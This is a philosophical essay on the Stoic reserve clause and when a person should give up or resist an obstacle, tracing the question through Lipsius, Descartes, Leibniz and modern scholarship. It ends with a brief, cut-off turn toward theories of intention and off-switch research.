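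Lipsius therefore lets a person yield based on a prognosis, before the outcome is certain. This is often sensible, but Solon is an awkward example, because rivals drove Peisistratus out of Athens within a few years. Although Peisistratus later returned, the signs had not been as clear as Solon thought.

Lipsius dedicated the book to the senate and people of Antwerp, who soon had to make this kind of judgement themselves. A Spanish army began besieging the city in 1584. In April 1585 the defenders used a ship full of explosives to blow a gap in the Spanish bridge that closed the river, but the relief fleet did not use the gap. Antwerp surrendered that August. A citizen who had given up in March, citing clear symptoms, would have been right about the result, but only because the fleet stayed where it was.

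Montaigne, whose first essays appeared in 1580, also denied that constancy means exposing oneself to harm. In *Of Constancie* (John Florio's 1603 translation), he writes that "all honest meanes" of protecting oneself from evils are commendable as well as tolerable. Because the means must be honest, the merchant may not offer a bribe, but he may try any argument he can think of.

### Descartes and the safer road

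Descartes drew up a temporary moral code in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) to live by while he examined all his other opinions. Its third maxim was to try to master himself rather than fortune, and to change his desires rather than the order of the world. He says that once we have done our best with things outside us, whatever we still fail to achieve is absolutely impossible for us.

Descartes calls an outcome "impossible" only after a person has done his best to achieve it, though the word is strong for a voyage that might have succeeded if the harbour master had been in a better mood. The merchant cannot call the voyage impossible on the evening before the decision and use this as a reason to stay at home. If he has paid his dues and argued his case, and the ship is still at its mooring at noon the next day, he can call the voyage impossible and has no reason to torment himself about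 it.

Descartes blurs this distinction when he recommends that we regard all external goods as equally beyond our power. A sick man will then want health no more than he wants a body as durable as diamond, and a prisoner will want freedom no more than he wants wings. The advice is reasonable for a patient whose doctor has run out of treatments, but dangerous for one who has just noticed a fever, because he might not call a doctor. Descartes admits that it takes long practice to see things this way, but he does not explain how someone who has acquired the habit can avoid using it too soon.

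Descartes's second maxim provides some protection against giving up too easily. He says that travellers lost in a forest should keep walking as straight as they can in one direction and not turn aside for weak reasons, even if they chose the direction by chance. A merchant who followed this maxim would not abandon his voyage because somebody had complained.

Descartes would also be slow to promise the harbour master that he would stay if ordered to and, like Seneca, would have been unlikely to swear Regulus's oath. Under his first maxim he avoids extremes, including any promise that takes away some of one's freedom. He expects his judgement to improve and does not want to bind himself to something he may later think wrong. He does not object to laws that hold people to their vows and contracts, since such laws help weak minds to persevere and make trade secure.

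Descartes returned to the subject in *Passions of the soul* (1649), where he sorted desires by what their fulfilment depends on. He held that we cannot desire too strongly what depends only on our own free will, because doing the good that is in our power is being virtuous. We should not passionately desire what does not depend on us at all, because it may not happen and thinking about it distracts us from things we could achieve. His remedy is to remember that nothing can happen except as Providence has determined from all eternity.

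Most desires fall between these extremes, since their fulfilment depends partly on us and partly on other causes. Descartes advises us to desire only the part that depends on us. He thinks we should regard the rest as already fixed, so that we do not waste our longing on it, but should still consider how likely each outcome is when we decide what to do.

Descartes asks us to suppose that we have business in a place we can reach by two roads, one of which is usually much safer. Providence may have decreed that we will be robbed on the safer road and would travel unharmed on the other. We still have reason to choose the safer road, because we know that it is usually safer and do not know the decree. If we take it and meet robbers, we have done the best we could with what we knew, and we have no good reason to wish that we had been spared.

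The traveller resembles Antipater's archer, but his example, unlike the archer's, also shows how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. He uses ordinary information about roads and does not need to guess what Providence intends.

Descartes's example ends when the robbers appear, but the traveller still has decisions to make. He can run, shout for help, hand over his purse or draw his sword, and some of these are more likely to save his life than others. He has already met the robbers but has not yet lost his purse, so by the same reasoning he used at the fork, he should compare his chances again.

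The merchant needs more than the odds to decide how to act, however. If he considered only his chances of sailing, he might well bribe the clerk or leave in the dark. Descartes would condemn the bribe, since he thinks virtue consists in always doing what one judges to be best. But a person must already have that judgement when he chooses between two roads, because he cannot get it from the number of robberies on each.

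### Leibniz on God's presumed will

In section 4 of *Discourse on Metaphysics*, Leibniz gives one of the clearest statements of how a person can accept whatever happens and still try to change what will happen next. He wrote this short work during a few free days in the Harz mountains, where he had travelled in January 1686. He was trying to improve the mines there with wind machines and pumps of his own invention, but the project eventually failed.

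Leibniz argues that a person who loves someone takes pleasure in that person's perfection and actions. God always acts in the best possible way, so anyone who loves God will be satisfied with what God has done. Forcing ourselves to be patient is not enough. Leibniz compares people who are dissatisfied with God's government to discontented subjects, who are not very different from rebels.

He immediately limits this satisfaction to the past. For the future, he says, we must not be quietists, the followers of the Spanish priest Miguel de Molinos, who recommended passive contemplation and complete resignation to God's will. He thinks it would be ridiculous to wait "with arms folded" to see what God will do. We must act on what we presume God's will to be, as far as we can judge it, by trying with all our might to contribute to the general good, and especially to improve whatever is near us and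 within our reach.

Failure may show that God did not want our efforts to succeed at present, but Leibniz denies that it shows God did not want us to make them. For Leibniz, God is the best of masters and demands only the right intention. It is for God to know the right time and place for a good plan to succeed.

Leibniz removes a worry that the Stoic texts leave open. If the merchant thinks his failure shows him what Zeus wanted, he may conclude that he spent the previous evening working against Zeus. Chrysippus could have told him that he was not, but Leibniz states outright that God can want the attempt without wanting it to succeed.

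In section 7, Leibniz also distinguishes what God wills from what he only permits, which makes God's will more useful as a guide. God wills actions that are good in themselves, and sometimes commands them, even when they do not take place. He does not will actions that are bad in themselves, but he may permit them because he can draw a greater good from them. So when a rival bribes the harbour master to detain the ship, God has permitted the bribe, and the merchant need not infer that God disapproves of his voyage.

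Brennan objects that the clause "unless it goes against Zeus' plan" is true whatever the merchant does. Leibniz's notion of God's presumed will also escapes this objection, because the merchant estimates God's will beforehand, from what a perfectly good master would want, and his estimate can be wrong. He might presume that God wants him to deliver his oil, then learn that there is fever on board and presume the opposite.

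But he makes the estimate himself, just as Seneca's promiser judged his own exceptions, and he will easily persuade himself that the general good requires oil in Rhodes.

### Patience with and without hope

Leibniz thought he had improved on both the Stoics and Descartes. In *Discourse on Metaphysics*, a chapter named after the work it discusses, Strickland reports that in 1679 Leibniz summed up Descartes's position as "patience without hope". According to Strickland, Leibniz associated the Stoics and Descartes with a forced patience in which we just wait to see how things turn out. Strickland describes Leibniz's own view as a Christianized Stoicism that combines patience with hope.

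The charge is unfair as a description of what they did. Descartes's maxim applies only after we have done our best, and Chrysippus wanted the sick man to call the doctor. The charge is stronger as a claim about how they felt afterwards. Descartes tells a man who has failed that he could not have succeeded, whereas Leibniz tells him that his good intention was not wasted and that the plan may succeed at a better time.

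Leibniz was fairer to the Stoics in the preface to his *Theodicy* (1710), where he distinguished three attitudes to fate. He named the worst *Fatum Mahometanum*, or fate "after the Turkish fashion", citing only hearsay that Turks did not avoid danger or even leave places infected with plague. *Leibniz and the Religion of the Mohammadans* concludes that he knew very little about Islamic doctrine.

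Leibniz says that Stoic fate was not as bleak as people claimed. It did not stop the Stoics from looking after their affairs, and it made them calm, because they saw that worrying about the inevitable was pointless. But he thinks that necessity alone can produce only a forced patience, not contentment. Under Christian fate, a person does his duty and is content with the result, both because he has a good master and because he cannot resist.

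Leibniz overstates the contrast between Stoics and Christians. A Stoic who followed Epictetus and regarded his losses as things he had given back to God had much the same reason for contentment that Leibniz gives to Christians. But he lacked the Christian's confidence that God cares for every detail of each person's future.

Leibniz describes people who hold the "Turkish" view without admitting it. Most people will run out of a house that is about to collapse, and will dig up a half-buried treasure without waiting for fate to do it. But when the danger is distant and the remedy unpleasant, they become fatalists. When told to improve their diet, they answer that their days are numbered, but once they fall ill they try the most absurd cures. Leibniz says people are wrong to call this trusting in providence, because nobody can really trust in providence until he has done his duty.

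He also notices that if the argument were valid, it would apply to easy cases as well as hard ones. The merchant could use this to check his own reasoning. If he would mend a torn sail without asking whether God wanted him to leave port, he should not ask it when he has to spend two hours in an office arguing about port dues.

### Deciding that an event is over

Leibniz says in the same preface that we should try to discover God's will by doing what seems to fit his commands best, until God declares his will "by the event". The merchant may therefore resist until the event, by any means that God would presumably approve, though it is hard to say when the event has occurred.

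Suppose the harbour master gives the order at dawn. The merchant should now be content that the order was given, because that is in the past. But it is still undecided whether the ship will be in port at noon, and whether the merchant will obey, appeal or cut his mooring ropes. Everything he can choose lies in the future, so he could be perfectly content that the order was given and still spend the morning planning to get round it.

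So the division between past and future never by itself requires anyone to stop. If the merchant stops, he does so because he presumes that God wants him to respect a lawful order, or to keep fever out of Rhodes. He needs views about authority and justice to reach that conclusion, and with those views he could reach it without considering the past.

The division is no more help when the facts are uncertain. Suppose the ship does sail, a man falls overboard at night, and the crew search for him. After several hours in cold water he has almost certainly drowned, but nobody has seen the body, so the outcome is not yet known for certain. At some point the captain has to give up, while there is still a slight chance that the man is alive, because the search is taking the ship close to rocks and twenty other people are on board. He needs something like Lipsius's prognosis or Descartes's estimate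 of the odds. Leibniz could rightly reply that the captain should consider the general good, but the captain decides when to turn back by judging the danger to the crew.

Failed plans raise a similar problem. Leibniz says only that the outcome may show God did not wish an effort to succeed "at present", so a man can always try again next year. This is encouraging if his plan is good, but it creates a risk that he will never give up a bad one, whereas the risk with Lipsius is giving up too early. A man following Leibniz could spend money on a flooded mine for a decade, taking each failure to show only that the proper hour had not yet come.

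### What is left without providence

Voltaire made fun of Leibniz's optimism in *Candide* (1759). When a kind man falls into the sea off Lisbon, Candide wants to jump in after him, but his tutor Pangloss stops him by arguing that the harbour was made for this man to drown in. Leibniz would have sided with Candide, because he allowed satisfaction only with what had already happened, and the man might still have been rescued.

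A person who does not believe in providence can still follow most of Leibniz's advice about the future. She can ask what would do the most good instead of what God presumably wants, and Leibniz thought the two questions had the same answer. She can choose the safer road for Descartes's reasons, which concern only the roads. If robbers are waiting on it, she can still say she chose well, because she could judge only by what she knew at the time.

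People who accept necessity but do not believe in a good master cannot keep Leibniz's contentment so easily. Leibniz himself held that such necessity gives them tranquillity at most. If their ship hits a rock and sinks, they may see that grieving will not raise it, but they have no reason to think that the wreck was for the best or that their next voyage will succeed at a better time.

She may even be right to stay dissatisfied, because people who are angry about a wreck are more likely to make sure somebody marks the rock on the chart. Leibniz would answer that marking the rock is a future action, and that God presumably wants her to do it. He also allowed people to regret their own faults, so she could still blame herself for keeping a poor lookout. But if she had kept a good lookout and nobody was at fault, it is less clear that she would bother to correct the chart if she were completely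 satisfied with losing her ship.

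## Modern scholars on whether the clause changes the goal or only the forecast

Leibniz allowed people to be satisfied with an event once it had happened, and told them to keep working on whatever had not happened yet. A Stoic might hope to be satisfied before the outcome is known. If a merchant's aim tonight is "to sail unless something prevents me", he will achieve it whether or not the ship leaves in the morning.

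Modern scholars disagree about whether the reserve clause changes the Stoic's goal or only his forecast. On the conditional-impulse reading, the clause is part of the goal, so the Stoic aims to sail if nothing prevents it. On the hedged-belief reading, he aims simply to sail, and the clause belongs to his forecast of what will happen. The answer matters to the merchant because, if the clause is part of his goal, he is sure to get what he wants and has no reason to spend the evening arguing for it.

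### Two ways of changing the goal

In his 1894 study of Epictetus's ethics, the German scholar Adolf Bonhöffer took "with reservation" to mean that a person's real goal is the inner activity of willing rightly, not the outward activity, which circumstances can obstruct. On this reading, the merchant's real goal is to decide well about the voyage, which nobody in the harbour can stop him from doing.

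Brennan, who quotes this gloss, agrees that the Stoics had such an aim. The man at the baths wants to keep his will in good order as well as to wash. But Seneca's provisos concern ships, elections and business, and mention only what might get in the way. Willing rightly also cannot be the merchant's only goal, because he cannot work out what to do tonight from "will rightly" and has to go back to thinking about the voyage.

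In *Ethics and Human Action in Early Stoicism* (1985), Brad Inwood placed the change of goal in the proposition a person assents to. On the Stoic view, a person has an impulse when he assents to a proposition such as "it is fitting that I should be healthy". Inwood suggested that someone who acts with reservation adds a clause, and assents to "it is fitting that I should be healthy, unless something interferes". He held that such a person is never frustrated, never regrets anything and never has to change his mind.

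The proposal was attractive partly because it seemed to show the Stoics applying their famous logic of "if" sentences to their psychology. It also explained how a sage could want ordinary things like health without ever being at odds with Zeus. A. A. Long and David Sedley, who edited the standard collection of Hellenistic philosophical texts, adopted it, as did Martha Nussbaum.

Inwood did not settle exactly where in the proposition the proviso goes. Brennan therefore argues against a more definite version of the reading, which he calls "the standard view" and acknowledges is not quite Inwood's own.

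Inwood and some of his followers also used the clause to explain the emotions. The Stoics defined an emotion as an excessive impulse, and on this account an impulse is excessive when it leaves out the clause. Brennan thinks this is a confusion. A miser who wants money "unless Zeus wills otherwise" still believes that money is good, and that false belief is what makes his greed an emotion. If the merchant regards his profit as a preferred indifferent, he is free of greed even when he forgets the clause.

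### The proviso outside the impulse

Inwood's example of an impulse is "It befits me to eat this cake". It consists of a person, an action and the words "it befits", which turn a mere description of someone eating cake into a reason for eating it. Brennan points out that this leaves two places for a proviso. In the merchant's case they are:

- Outside: (It is fitting that I sail), unless something prevents me.
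- Inside: It is fitting that (I sail, unless something prevents me).

Someone who accepts the outside version does not yet have an impulse. Brennan imagines a man with two healthy legs who thinks that if a mad dog bit his leg and gave him gangrene, he would want it amputated. He does not want it amputated now, even slightly, and does nothing to bring that about. Similarly, the merchant has accepted only that sailing is fitting if nothing prevents him. He cannot act on this until he knows that nothing will, and he will hardly know that before he reaches Rhodes, so he never loads the ship.

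Placing the clause outside the impulse would not protect him from disappointment either, because his only impulse is to sail, and that impulse fails if the ship stays in port. Anyone who wants the clause to guarantee success has to place it inside the impulse.

### Three problems with putting it inside

One objection to the standard view is that it relies on the wrong kind of "if". "I sail, unless something prevents me" amounts to "if nothing prevents me, I sail". On the standard view, this sentence is true, and the impulse satisfied, when the merchant sails or something prevents him. That follows from the ancient logician Philo's rule, still taught in modern textbooks, that an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. By this rule, "if Athens is in Egypt, the merchant is king of Persia" is true just because Athens is not in Egypt.

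The Stoics rejected Philo's rule and held that an "if" sentence is true only when its first part conflicts with the denial of its second, as "it is day" conflicts with "it is not light". By their standard, the merchant could sail to Rhodes and back without making his sentence true, because a safe arrival does not create a conflict between two propositions. He would have to aim at the conflict itself, which is a strange goal for a merchant.

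*A truth that guides nothing.* Matters get no better if the proviso mentions Zeus. Brennan's argument runs as follows, with the merchant's ship as the example:

1. Whatever Zeus wills happens, and whatever happens is what Zeus wills.
2. Zeus has a will about everything, so he wills either that the ship sails or that it does not.
3. Suppose he does not will that it stays in port. Then by 2 he wills that it sails, and by 1 it sails.
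4. So the ship sails, unless Zeus wills that it does not.

The last line is true of every ship on every day, and a sage knows this. Brennan asks what it could mean to have an impulse towards something already known to be true, and compares it to having an impulse towards water's being H₂O. "I shall be ill, unless Zeus wills otherwise" is just as certain as "I shall be healthy, unless Zeus wills otherwise", so a man who aimed at the first would have no reason to behave differently from a man who aimed at the second.

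Treating the reserve clause as part of what a person wants raises a logical problem. Suppose a man wants it to be true that if Zeus does not will otherwise, he is healthy. By contraposition, this is equivalent to "if he is not healthy, Zeus wills otherwise", just as "if it is raining, the street is wet" is equivalent to "if the street is not wet, it is not raining". Contraposition is also valid in Stoic logic, where a conditional is true when its antecedent conflicts with the negation of its consequent, because conflict is symmetric. The man meant to submit to Zeus's will, but he now also wants Zeus to will his ill health if he falls ill.

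Ordinary provisos do not reverse like this. If I ask a friend to help me move house provided that he is free, I do not also wish him to be busy if he fails to turn up. One can turn "you had better be there, unless you are in hospital" into "you had better be in hospital, if you are not there", but only as a joke. The speaker wants what the main clause describes, and the proviso gives an excuse he would accept.

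These arguments show that the Stoics could not have stated a conditional impulse in their own logic, but as Brennan acknowledges, wanting something with a proviso may still be coherent. He suspects that the best analysis would come from recent work on conditional obligation and on "non-monotonic" logics, in which a conclusion may hold by default and lapse when new information arrives. For example, if we are told that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that she flies, and we withdraw that conclusion when we learn that she is a penguin. The merchant might likewise have a default impulse to sail, but the logic does not specify which news cancels it, so someone has to decide whether a complaint is enough or whether it takes a chain across the harbour mouth.

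### "Walk, and if not, sit down"

Chrysippus discussed commands with conditions in them in his *Logical Questions*, part of which survives on a damaged papyrus from Herculaneum. One example is "walk, and if not, sit down". He seems to say that this is meaningless as a single command, and that people normally use it to mean "best of all, walk; but if you do not, sit down". The Stoics treated an impulse as a command that a person gives himself, so the passage may also be relevant to impulses.

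Brennan denies that this is the reserve clause, because the condition in such a command refers back to an earlier command. If we make Zeus's will the condition, the man first orders Zeus to make him ill and then asks for health as second best. A more sensible example would be "let me be healthy tomorrow; but if I am not, let me be ill". Brennan suggests that people might have practised such commands to learn to have the right simple impulse at the right time.

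The command to walk or sit describes the merchant's attitude better than a conditional impulse does, because it ranks the two outcomes. He is to sail, and staying in port is his fallback. But "and if not" leaves open how long he has to try before he may stay in port.

### A plain impulse and a hedged forecast

Brennan's own solution removes the proviso from the impulse. The merchant judges, without qualification, that it is fitting for him to sail. Alongside this judgment, he has a belief about the future, "I shall sail, unless Zeus wills otherwise."

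The texts support him well. In Chrysippus's remark about the foot, neither the impulse towards health nor the one towards illness contains an "if". Seneca attaches his "if" clauses to predictions and promises, never to wishes, and he admits that things do not always go as the sage wished. He also speaks of events resisting the sage's plans, which would be impossible if every outcome fulfilled them.

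The clause "unless Zeus wills otherwise" is empty, which makes it useless as an aim but harmless in a forecast. The sage cannot assent to "I shall be healthy tomorrow", but he can safely believe that he will be healthy unless he is not. His impulse still leads him to eat properly and keep away from cliffs. That impulse can also amount to knowledge, because its content is only that health is worth his pursuing, which remains true even if he wakes up ill.

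The sage has slightly more than a tautology to guide him. According to Brennan, he cannot know that he will be alive tomorrow, but he can know that it is *reasonable* that he will be. From this he can work out that it is reasonable to have dinner. So a Stoic may take likelihoods into account without claiming to know the future.

When the failure becomes clear, the sage drops the impulse. If he kept wanting what he could no longer have, he would suffer. He would also be wishing the present were different, which is foolish, and implying that he knew better than Zeus, which is impious. But he drops no more than he has to. Brennan's sage accepts a full day of illness if he has a twenty-four-hour flu, and a lifetime of limping if an injury has permanently lamed him. If a merchant's patched hull needs until noon to dry, he can give up on sailing at ten and still want to sail at one.

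### Objections to the hedged belief

*O impulso com reserva no estoicismo antigo* (Paranhos 2021) reports that Jacques Brunschwig objected to this solution in 2005 on the grounds that a belief which is bound to be true adds nothing to the impulse it accompanies. For example, believing that one will sail unless one does not would not prepare anyone for disappointment.

That criticism of the formula is fair, but the idea behind the formula survives. The merchant is prepared by the thought that something really may stop him, and this thought is not empty, because plenty of people set out without having considered it. Brennan cites Epictetus's advice to say to oneself, while kissing one's child, "tomorrow you may die". A parent who says this is facing a real possibility. The sage's tautology is better regarded as the most he may assert about the outcome, and his awareness of danger as the source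 of the benefit.

The Greek wording is a bigger problem for Brennan's reading. Marcus writes of having an impulse with reservation, and Epictetus tells the beginner to use impulse "with reservation". Both attach the phrase to the impulse, and neither mentions a forecast. Brennan can answer that "with" may mean only that the reservation accompanies the impulse, not that it is part of it. But in the same sentence Epictetus also says "lightly", which describes the impulse itself.

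Reydams-Schils, reviewing Brennan's later book *The Stoic Life*, objects to his definition of impulse as assent to an impression. On the standard Stoic view, animals and small children have impulses but do not assent to anything, so impulse and assent may be separate functions. If they are, "with reservation" need not be a clause in any proposition, and might instead describe a manner of wanting. But an adult's impulse does involve assent. It is also hard to say what a reserved manner of wanting would be, apart from a readiness to stop, which brings back the question of when to stop.

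Seneca's promises also fit badly with Brennan's reading, on which the clause hedges a belief about what will happen. "If I can" might qualify a forecast, but "if I ought" cannot, because a man who promises a gift on the unstated condition that he ought to give it is limiting what he has undertaken to do. Brennan's reading works best for voyages and illnesses, and the exceptions to promises need another explanation.

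### Nothing contrary to the sage's impulse

The strongest evidence for the conditional-impulse reading is the passage in Stobaeus. According to it, nothing goes against the sage's desires, impulses or purposes because he acts with reservation, and he has foreseen any "opposed things" that befall him. This sounds like a guarantee that he always gets what he wants.

Brennan looks at the end of Stobaeus's sentence. If opposed things befall the sage, even ones he foresaw, they must oppose something of his, most naturally the desires and impulses just mentioned. Stobaeus would then be contradicting his own claim that nothing goes against the sage's impulse.

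Brennan removes the contradiction by distinguishing the sage's past impulses from his present ones. Yesterday the sage had an impulse to be healthy today, but he woke up ill this morning, so that impulse failed. As soon as he realised he was ill, he replaced it with an impulse to be ill, so nothing happening to him now is contrary to his present impulses. He could make the change quickly because he had foreseen that he might fall ill.

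Brennan's argument depends a little on the translation. *Desire and impulse in Epictetus and the Older Stoics* uses a translation with "nothing adverse", and an illness might be adverse to a man without thwarting any particular wish. Long and Sedley use "obstacles", and an obstacle must obstruct something, so Brennan's point stands on their translation.

A sceptic could say that this makes the sage's invulnerability too easy, since anyone can claim that nothing goes against his wishes if he is allowed to change them whenever something does. The Stoics would answer that hardly anyone manages to change his wishes this way, because most people keep wanting what they have lost long after it is gone.

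Stobaeus also says that the sage's *desire* comes with reservation. This is odd, because the early Stoics used "desire" for the pursuit of the good, which for a sage means virtue. Inwood suggests that "desire" here covers the pursuit of what merely seems good, which a person might be mistaken about. Brennan replies that the passage is explicitly about the sage, who does not make that mistake, but he offers no explanation of his own.

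Stobaeus may have included desire because even virtue can be lost, as Chrysippus reportedly held, through drunkenness or melancholy. A sage who agreed with Chrysippus would have to hedge his forecast that he will be virtuous next year. He would surely not hedge the aim, since a Stoic who wanted to be virtuous "unless Zeus wills otherwise" would have to be content with becoming vicious. If this is why Stobaeus included desire, the passage supports the hedged-belief reading over the view that the clause changes the goal, which it seemed to prove.

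### Matching events to desires

Brennan finds the same policy of changing one's desires in some verses by Cleanthes, who led the school between Zeno and Chrysippus. Reason asks Spirit what it wants, and Spirit answers that it wants to do everything it wishes. Asked to repeat this, Spirit says it wants things to turn out exactly as it desires. On Brennan's interpretation, the second answer lets Reason argue that Spirit can get what it wants just as well by fitting its desires to events. Since we control our desires completely and external events not at all, Spirit should adjust its desires.

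That advice suits a ship that has already sunk, but it is too quick for a complaint the harbour master has not yet decided, because the merchant still has some influence over the decision. If he wanted only for his desires to match events, he could stop wanting to sail, or could have avoided wanting to in the first place. Chrysippus did not recommend this, since he himself had an impulse towards health that might fail.

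### What each reading implies for resistance

Suppose the hedged-belief reading is right, and the merchant hears about the complaint. He still thinks it fitting to sail. He already believed that something might prevent him, and now he has a better idea what. His forecast is gloomier, but he has the same reason to see the harbour master as he would have to mend a torn sail.

Brennan comes close to saying that he must go. People know Zeus's intentions mainly as general rules, which have exceptions. Human beings have two legs, for example, but a man may lose one to a falling stone, and caribou begin to breed in their fourth year, but some are eaten as calves. Another general rule is that human beings keep themselves healthy. Brennan says it would be "culpable" for a person to do anything but pursue his health until he learns that he is an exception. The timid merchant who gives up because of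 a rumour treats himself as an exception before he has learned that he is one.

The merchant may give up before failure is certain, because his impulse is the judgement that sailing is fitting, and that judgement can become false while success is still possible. If he discovers fever among the crew, he should drop the plan even if the wind is fair and the harbour master would not stop him. Likewise, the captain searching for a man overboard may decide that going on is no longer fitting without knowing whether the man has drowned. The hedged belief therefore does not weaken the merchant's effort, but it also does not determine how much effort the voyage is worth or which methods are fair.

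On the conditional-impulse reading, a Stoic who plans to sail aims at sailing unless prevented. He achieves this if he persuades the harbour master to let the ship go and sails at noon, but he achieves it just as fully, and with less effort, if he stays in bed and the harbour master detains the ship. His aim therefore gives him no motive to resist.

He also has no motive to yield, though readers who take the clause as a form of submission tend to assume that he should. Going to the office and arguing until midnight would satisfy his aim exactly as well as staying at home. To explain why he submits or resists, we would have to add a preference for giving way or for sailing. A preference for sailing would explain his resistance by itself, and he would be back with something very like Brennan's plain impulse.

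Rachana Kamtekar still uses the conditional wording in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Discussing the effort to feed the hungry, which may fail, she describes Marcus's reservation as "making one's impulses conditional on what is fated to happen". Taken literally, this would mean that a Stoic aims to feed a hungry man unless the man is fated to starve, so someone who walked past and left him to starve would have fulfilled that aim. Kamtekar plainly does not mean this, since the point of the passage is Marcus's duty to feed people. The phrase is harmless if it only describes someone's readiness to adjust when his effort fails, but it is misleading as an account of what he is trying to do.

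### Why fate cannot decide

A merchant who contests the complaint may still worry that he is fighting Zeus. Epictetus uses "fighting God" to mean striving for what is impossible or what God has not granted. Before the decision, the merchant does not know whether his voyage is impossible or whether God has granted it.

Zeus will have willed both what he did and what came of it, whether he resists and wins, resists and loses, or gives way. So he cannot decide whether to resist by asking which choice agrees with fate.

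The fact that the complaint was made shows that Zeus wanted it made. But the merchant's wish to contest it arose from the same causes. If the complaint is a hint from Zeus that he should stay, then his wish to contest it is a hint that he should go and argue. Since both were fated, he needs some other reason to treat one as a message and the other as mere stubbornness.

This neutrality extends to wrongdoing. If a rival bribes the harbour master, the bribe was fated, and so is the merchant's bribe if he offers a larger one. The Stoics condemned injustice because it is vicious, even when it was fated. A Stoic deciding whether to resist likewise has to consider what justice and his own position require of him.

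Fate would stop being neutral only if he knew beforehand, perhaps from an oracle, that the ship would not sail whatever he did. But his reason for stopping would then be that the effort was useless, not that Zeus had willed the failure, and a shipwright who had inspected the hull could give him the same reason.

### Exceptions and turning

Brunschwig also tried to defend placing the proviso outside. He derived *hupexhairesis* from words for taking hold of something and removing it, hence for making an exception. In Paranhos's account, Brunschwig has an answer to each of Brennan's complaints about this placement. The impulse can fail, but it can also fail in Brennan's own version. And the agent does not have to wait until he is sure that nothing will prevent him, because he acts on his ordinary inclinations towards health or profit and finds out by acting whether there is an obstacle.

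Brunschwig saw that "If Zeus wills it, it is fitting that I sail" still leaves open what the merchant should think if Zeus does not will it. He therefore replaced "if" with "if and only if", so that the merchant also accepts that sailing is not fitting if Zeus has determined otherwise. When the merchant learns that the ship will not sail, he then has a reason to give up the impulse.

Under the new formula, if the harbour master detains the ship at dawn, it was never fitting for the merchant to sail, because Zeus had determined the detention all along. The merchant's effort the night before therefore rested on a mistake. Chrysippus thought the opposite, that a person rightly pursues health until he knows he is fated to be ill. Brennan, too, insists that falling ill does not show it was unreasonable to pursue health. Brunschwig could avoid the difficulty by making the condition what the merchant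 *knows* Zeus to have determined. His formula would then recommend much the same conduct as Brennan's.

Brunschwig is surely right that people discover obstacles by trying, but the merchant must already have an impulse in order to try. On the outside placement, he has one only if the condition holds, and he does not yet know whether it does. The "ordinary inclinations" that take him to the harbour master's office seem to be plain impulses.

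Brunschwig also distinguished reservation from what Marcus calls "turning" in *Meditations* 5.20, and took them to be two separate mental techniques. A man uses reservation to give up his impulse to be healthy, but this does not yet give him an impulse to be ill. Turning supplies the new impulse and directs it at the new situation. Paranhos thinks they are two aspects of a single movement, because the event that makes the man abandon his old impulse also shows him where to direct the next one.

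Brunschwig seems to have the stronger argument. A merchant whose ship cannot leave may calmly give up the voyage and then sit on the quay all day, not knowing what to do next. He has used reservation but has not yet turned to anything else. On either view, though, turning begins when the first plan is blocked, so it doesn't help us decide whether a pending complaint has blocked that plan.

### Contentment alongside effort

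In 2011, Richard Sorabji defended placing the reserve clause inside the impulse by expanding what the agent judges. As Paranhos reports the formula, the agent judges that it is appropriate for him to be healthy tomorrow and good that things should happen as nature determines, or, if he is not healthy, that it is still good that they should. Paranhos accepts the logic but objects that the clause has to stay outside the impulse so that the agent can abandon that first impulse.

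Sorabji's formula accounts for effort clearly better than Inwood's. The merchant has something definite to pursue, and if he does not get it, he can still be glad that nature took its course. But nature will take its course whatever he does, so only the first half of the formula can give him a reason to go to the harbour master.

Pierre Hadot, whose 1992 book on Marcus was translated into English as *The Inner Citadel*, separated contentment from effort in another way. He found three disciplines in Epictetus and Marcus. The discipline of desire trains a person to be content with whatever happens, the discipline of action trains him to treat others justly and follow reasonable probabilities, and the third trains judgement. A merchant who followed Hadot could accept the complaint under the discipline of desire and contest it under the discipline of action.

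This gives a sensible result, but critics have faulted the psychology. According to a 1998 review of the translation of *The Inner Citadel* in Bryn Mawr Classical Review, Hadot overlooked why Epictetus separated desire from impulse, which was that people who do not yet know what is good should suspend desire and act on impulse with reservation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamtekar adds that for the Stoics our reactions to events are also impulses, so acceptance cannot be assigned to a separate category. The merchant does not need separate categories. He can consistently accept that somebody has complained and judge it fitting to reply, because the two concern different things.

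Jacob Klein, in *Desire and impulse in Epictetus and the Older Stoics*, challenges Inwood and Brennan's shared assumption that a Stoic can act simply because he judges a preferred indifferent worth selecting. Klein argues that a standing belief about what is good or bad lies behind every such judgement. For example, a man's thinking it fitting to open a safe does not explain why he opens it, but his thinking that money is good would. In other circumstances, the same belief might lead him to invest the money or bury it.

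Klein's argument affects how the merchant will resist obstacles, though it is not about the reserve clause. Suppose two merchants both judge it fitting to see the harbour master tonight. One believes that profit is good. The other believes that only acting well is good, and that a merchant acts well by trying to deliver his oil. Both make the same case to the harbour master, and both may add "if nothing prevents". But if the clerk asked for a bribe, the first might pay it to protect his profit, while the second would refuse if he thought paying was acting badly.

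## What would make an agent accept an interruption in advance

A merchant who refuses to bribe the clerk may still load his ship at night and leave before the harbour master decides anything. The reserve clause, "if nothing prevents", does not require him to wait; for that he needs a further commitment. Philosophers of intention, and more recently researchers who study machines with off-switches, have worked out fairly exactly how he would act under various commitments.

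### A condition that is hardly a condition

Davidson (1978), in *Intending*, discusses a conversation invented by the philosopher Paul Grice. A man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may not be there, because the police want to question him that afternoon and he may be in prison by the evening. Grice thought that, strictly speaking, people intend only what they are sure they will do, so the man should have said something else, perhaps that he intended to go if he was not in prison.

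Davidson objects that such corrections never end, because nobody could list everything that might stop the man from going. He will also miss the concert if he changes his mind, or if something other than prison gets in his way. If he adds those provisos, he intends to go "if nothing prevents me, if I don't change my mind" and so on, which Davidson calls nearly empty. Davidson concludes that the man's first statement was misleading but accurate, since he does intend to go but also doubts that he will get there.

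For Davidson, a genuine condition is one the agent already regards as a reason for acting. Someone who dislikes loud music may intend to leave a party early if the music is too loud, because the noise is a reason to leave. A locked door would stop him from leaving, but it would not be a reason for or against leaving.

By this test, "I shall sail, if nothing prevents" expresses a plain intention to sail, as it does on the hedged-belief reading. "I shall sail unless the harbour master forbids it" is different, because the merchant may think a lawful order is a reason to stay, whereas a broken hull would keep him in port whatever he thought.

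### Intending to stay if ordered

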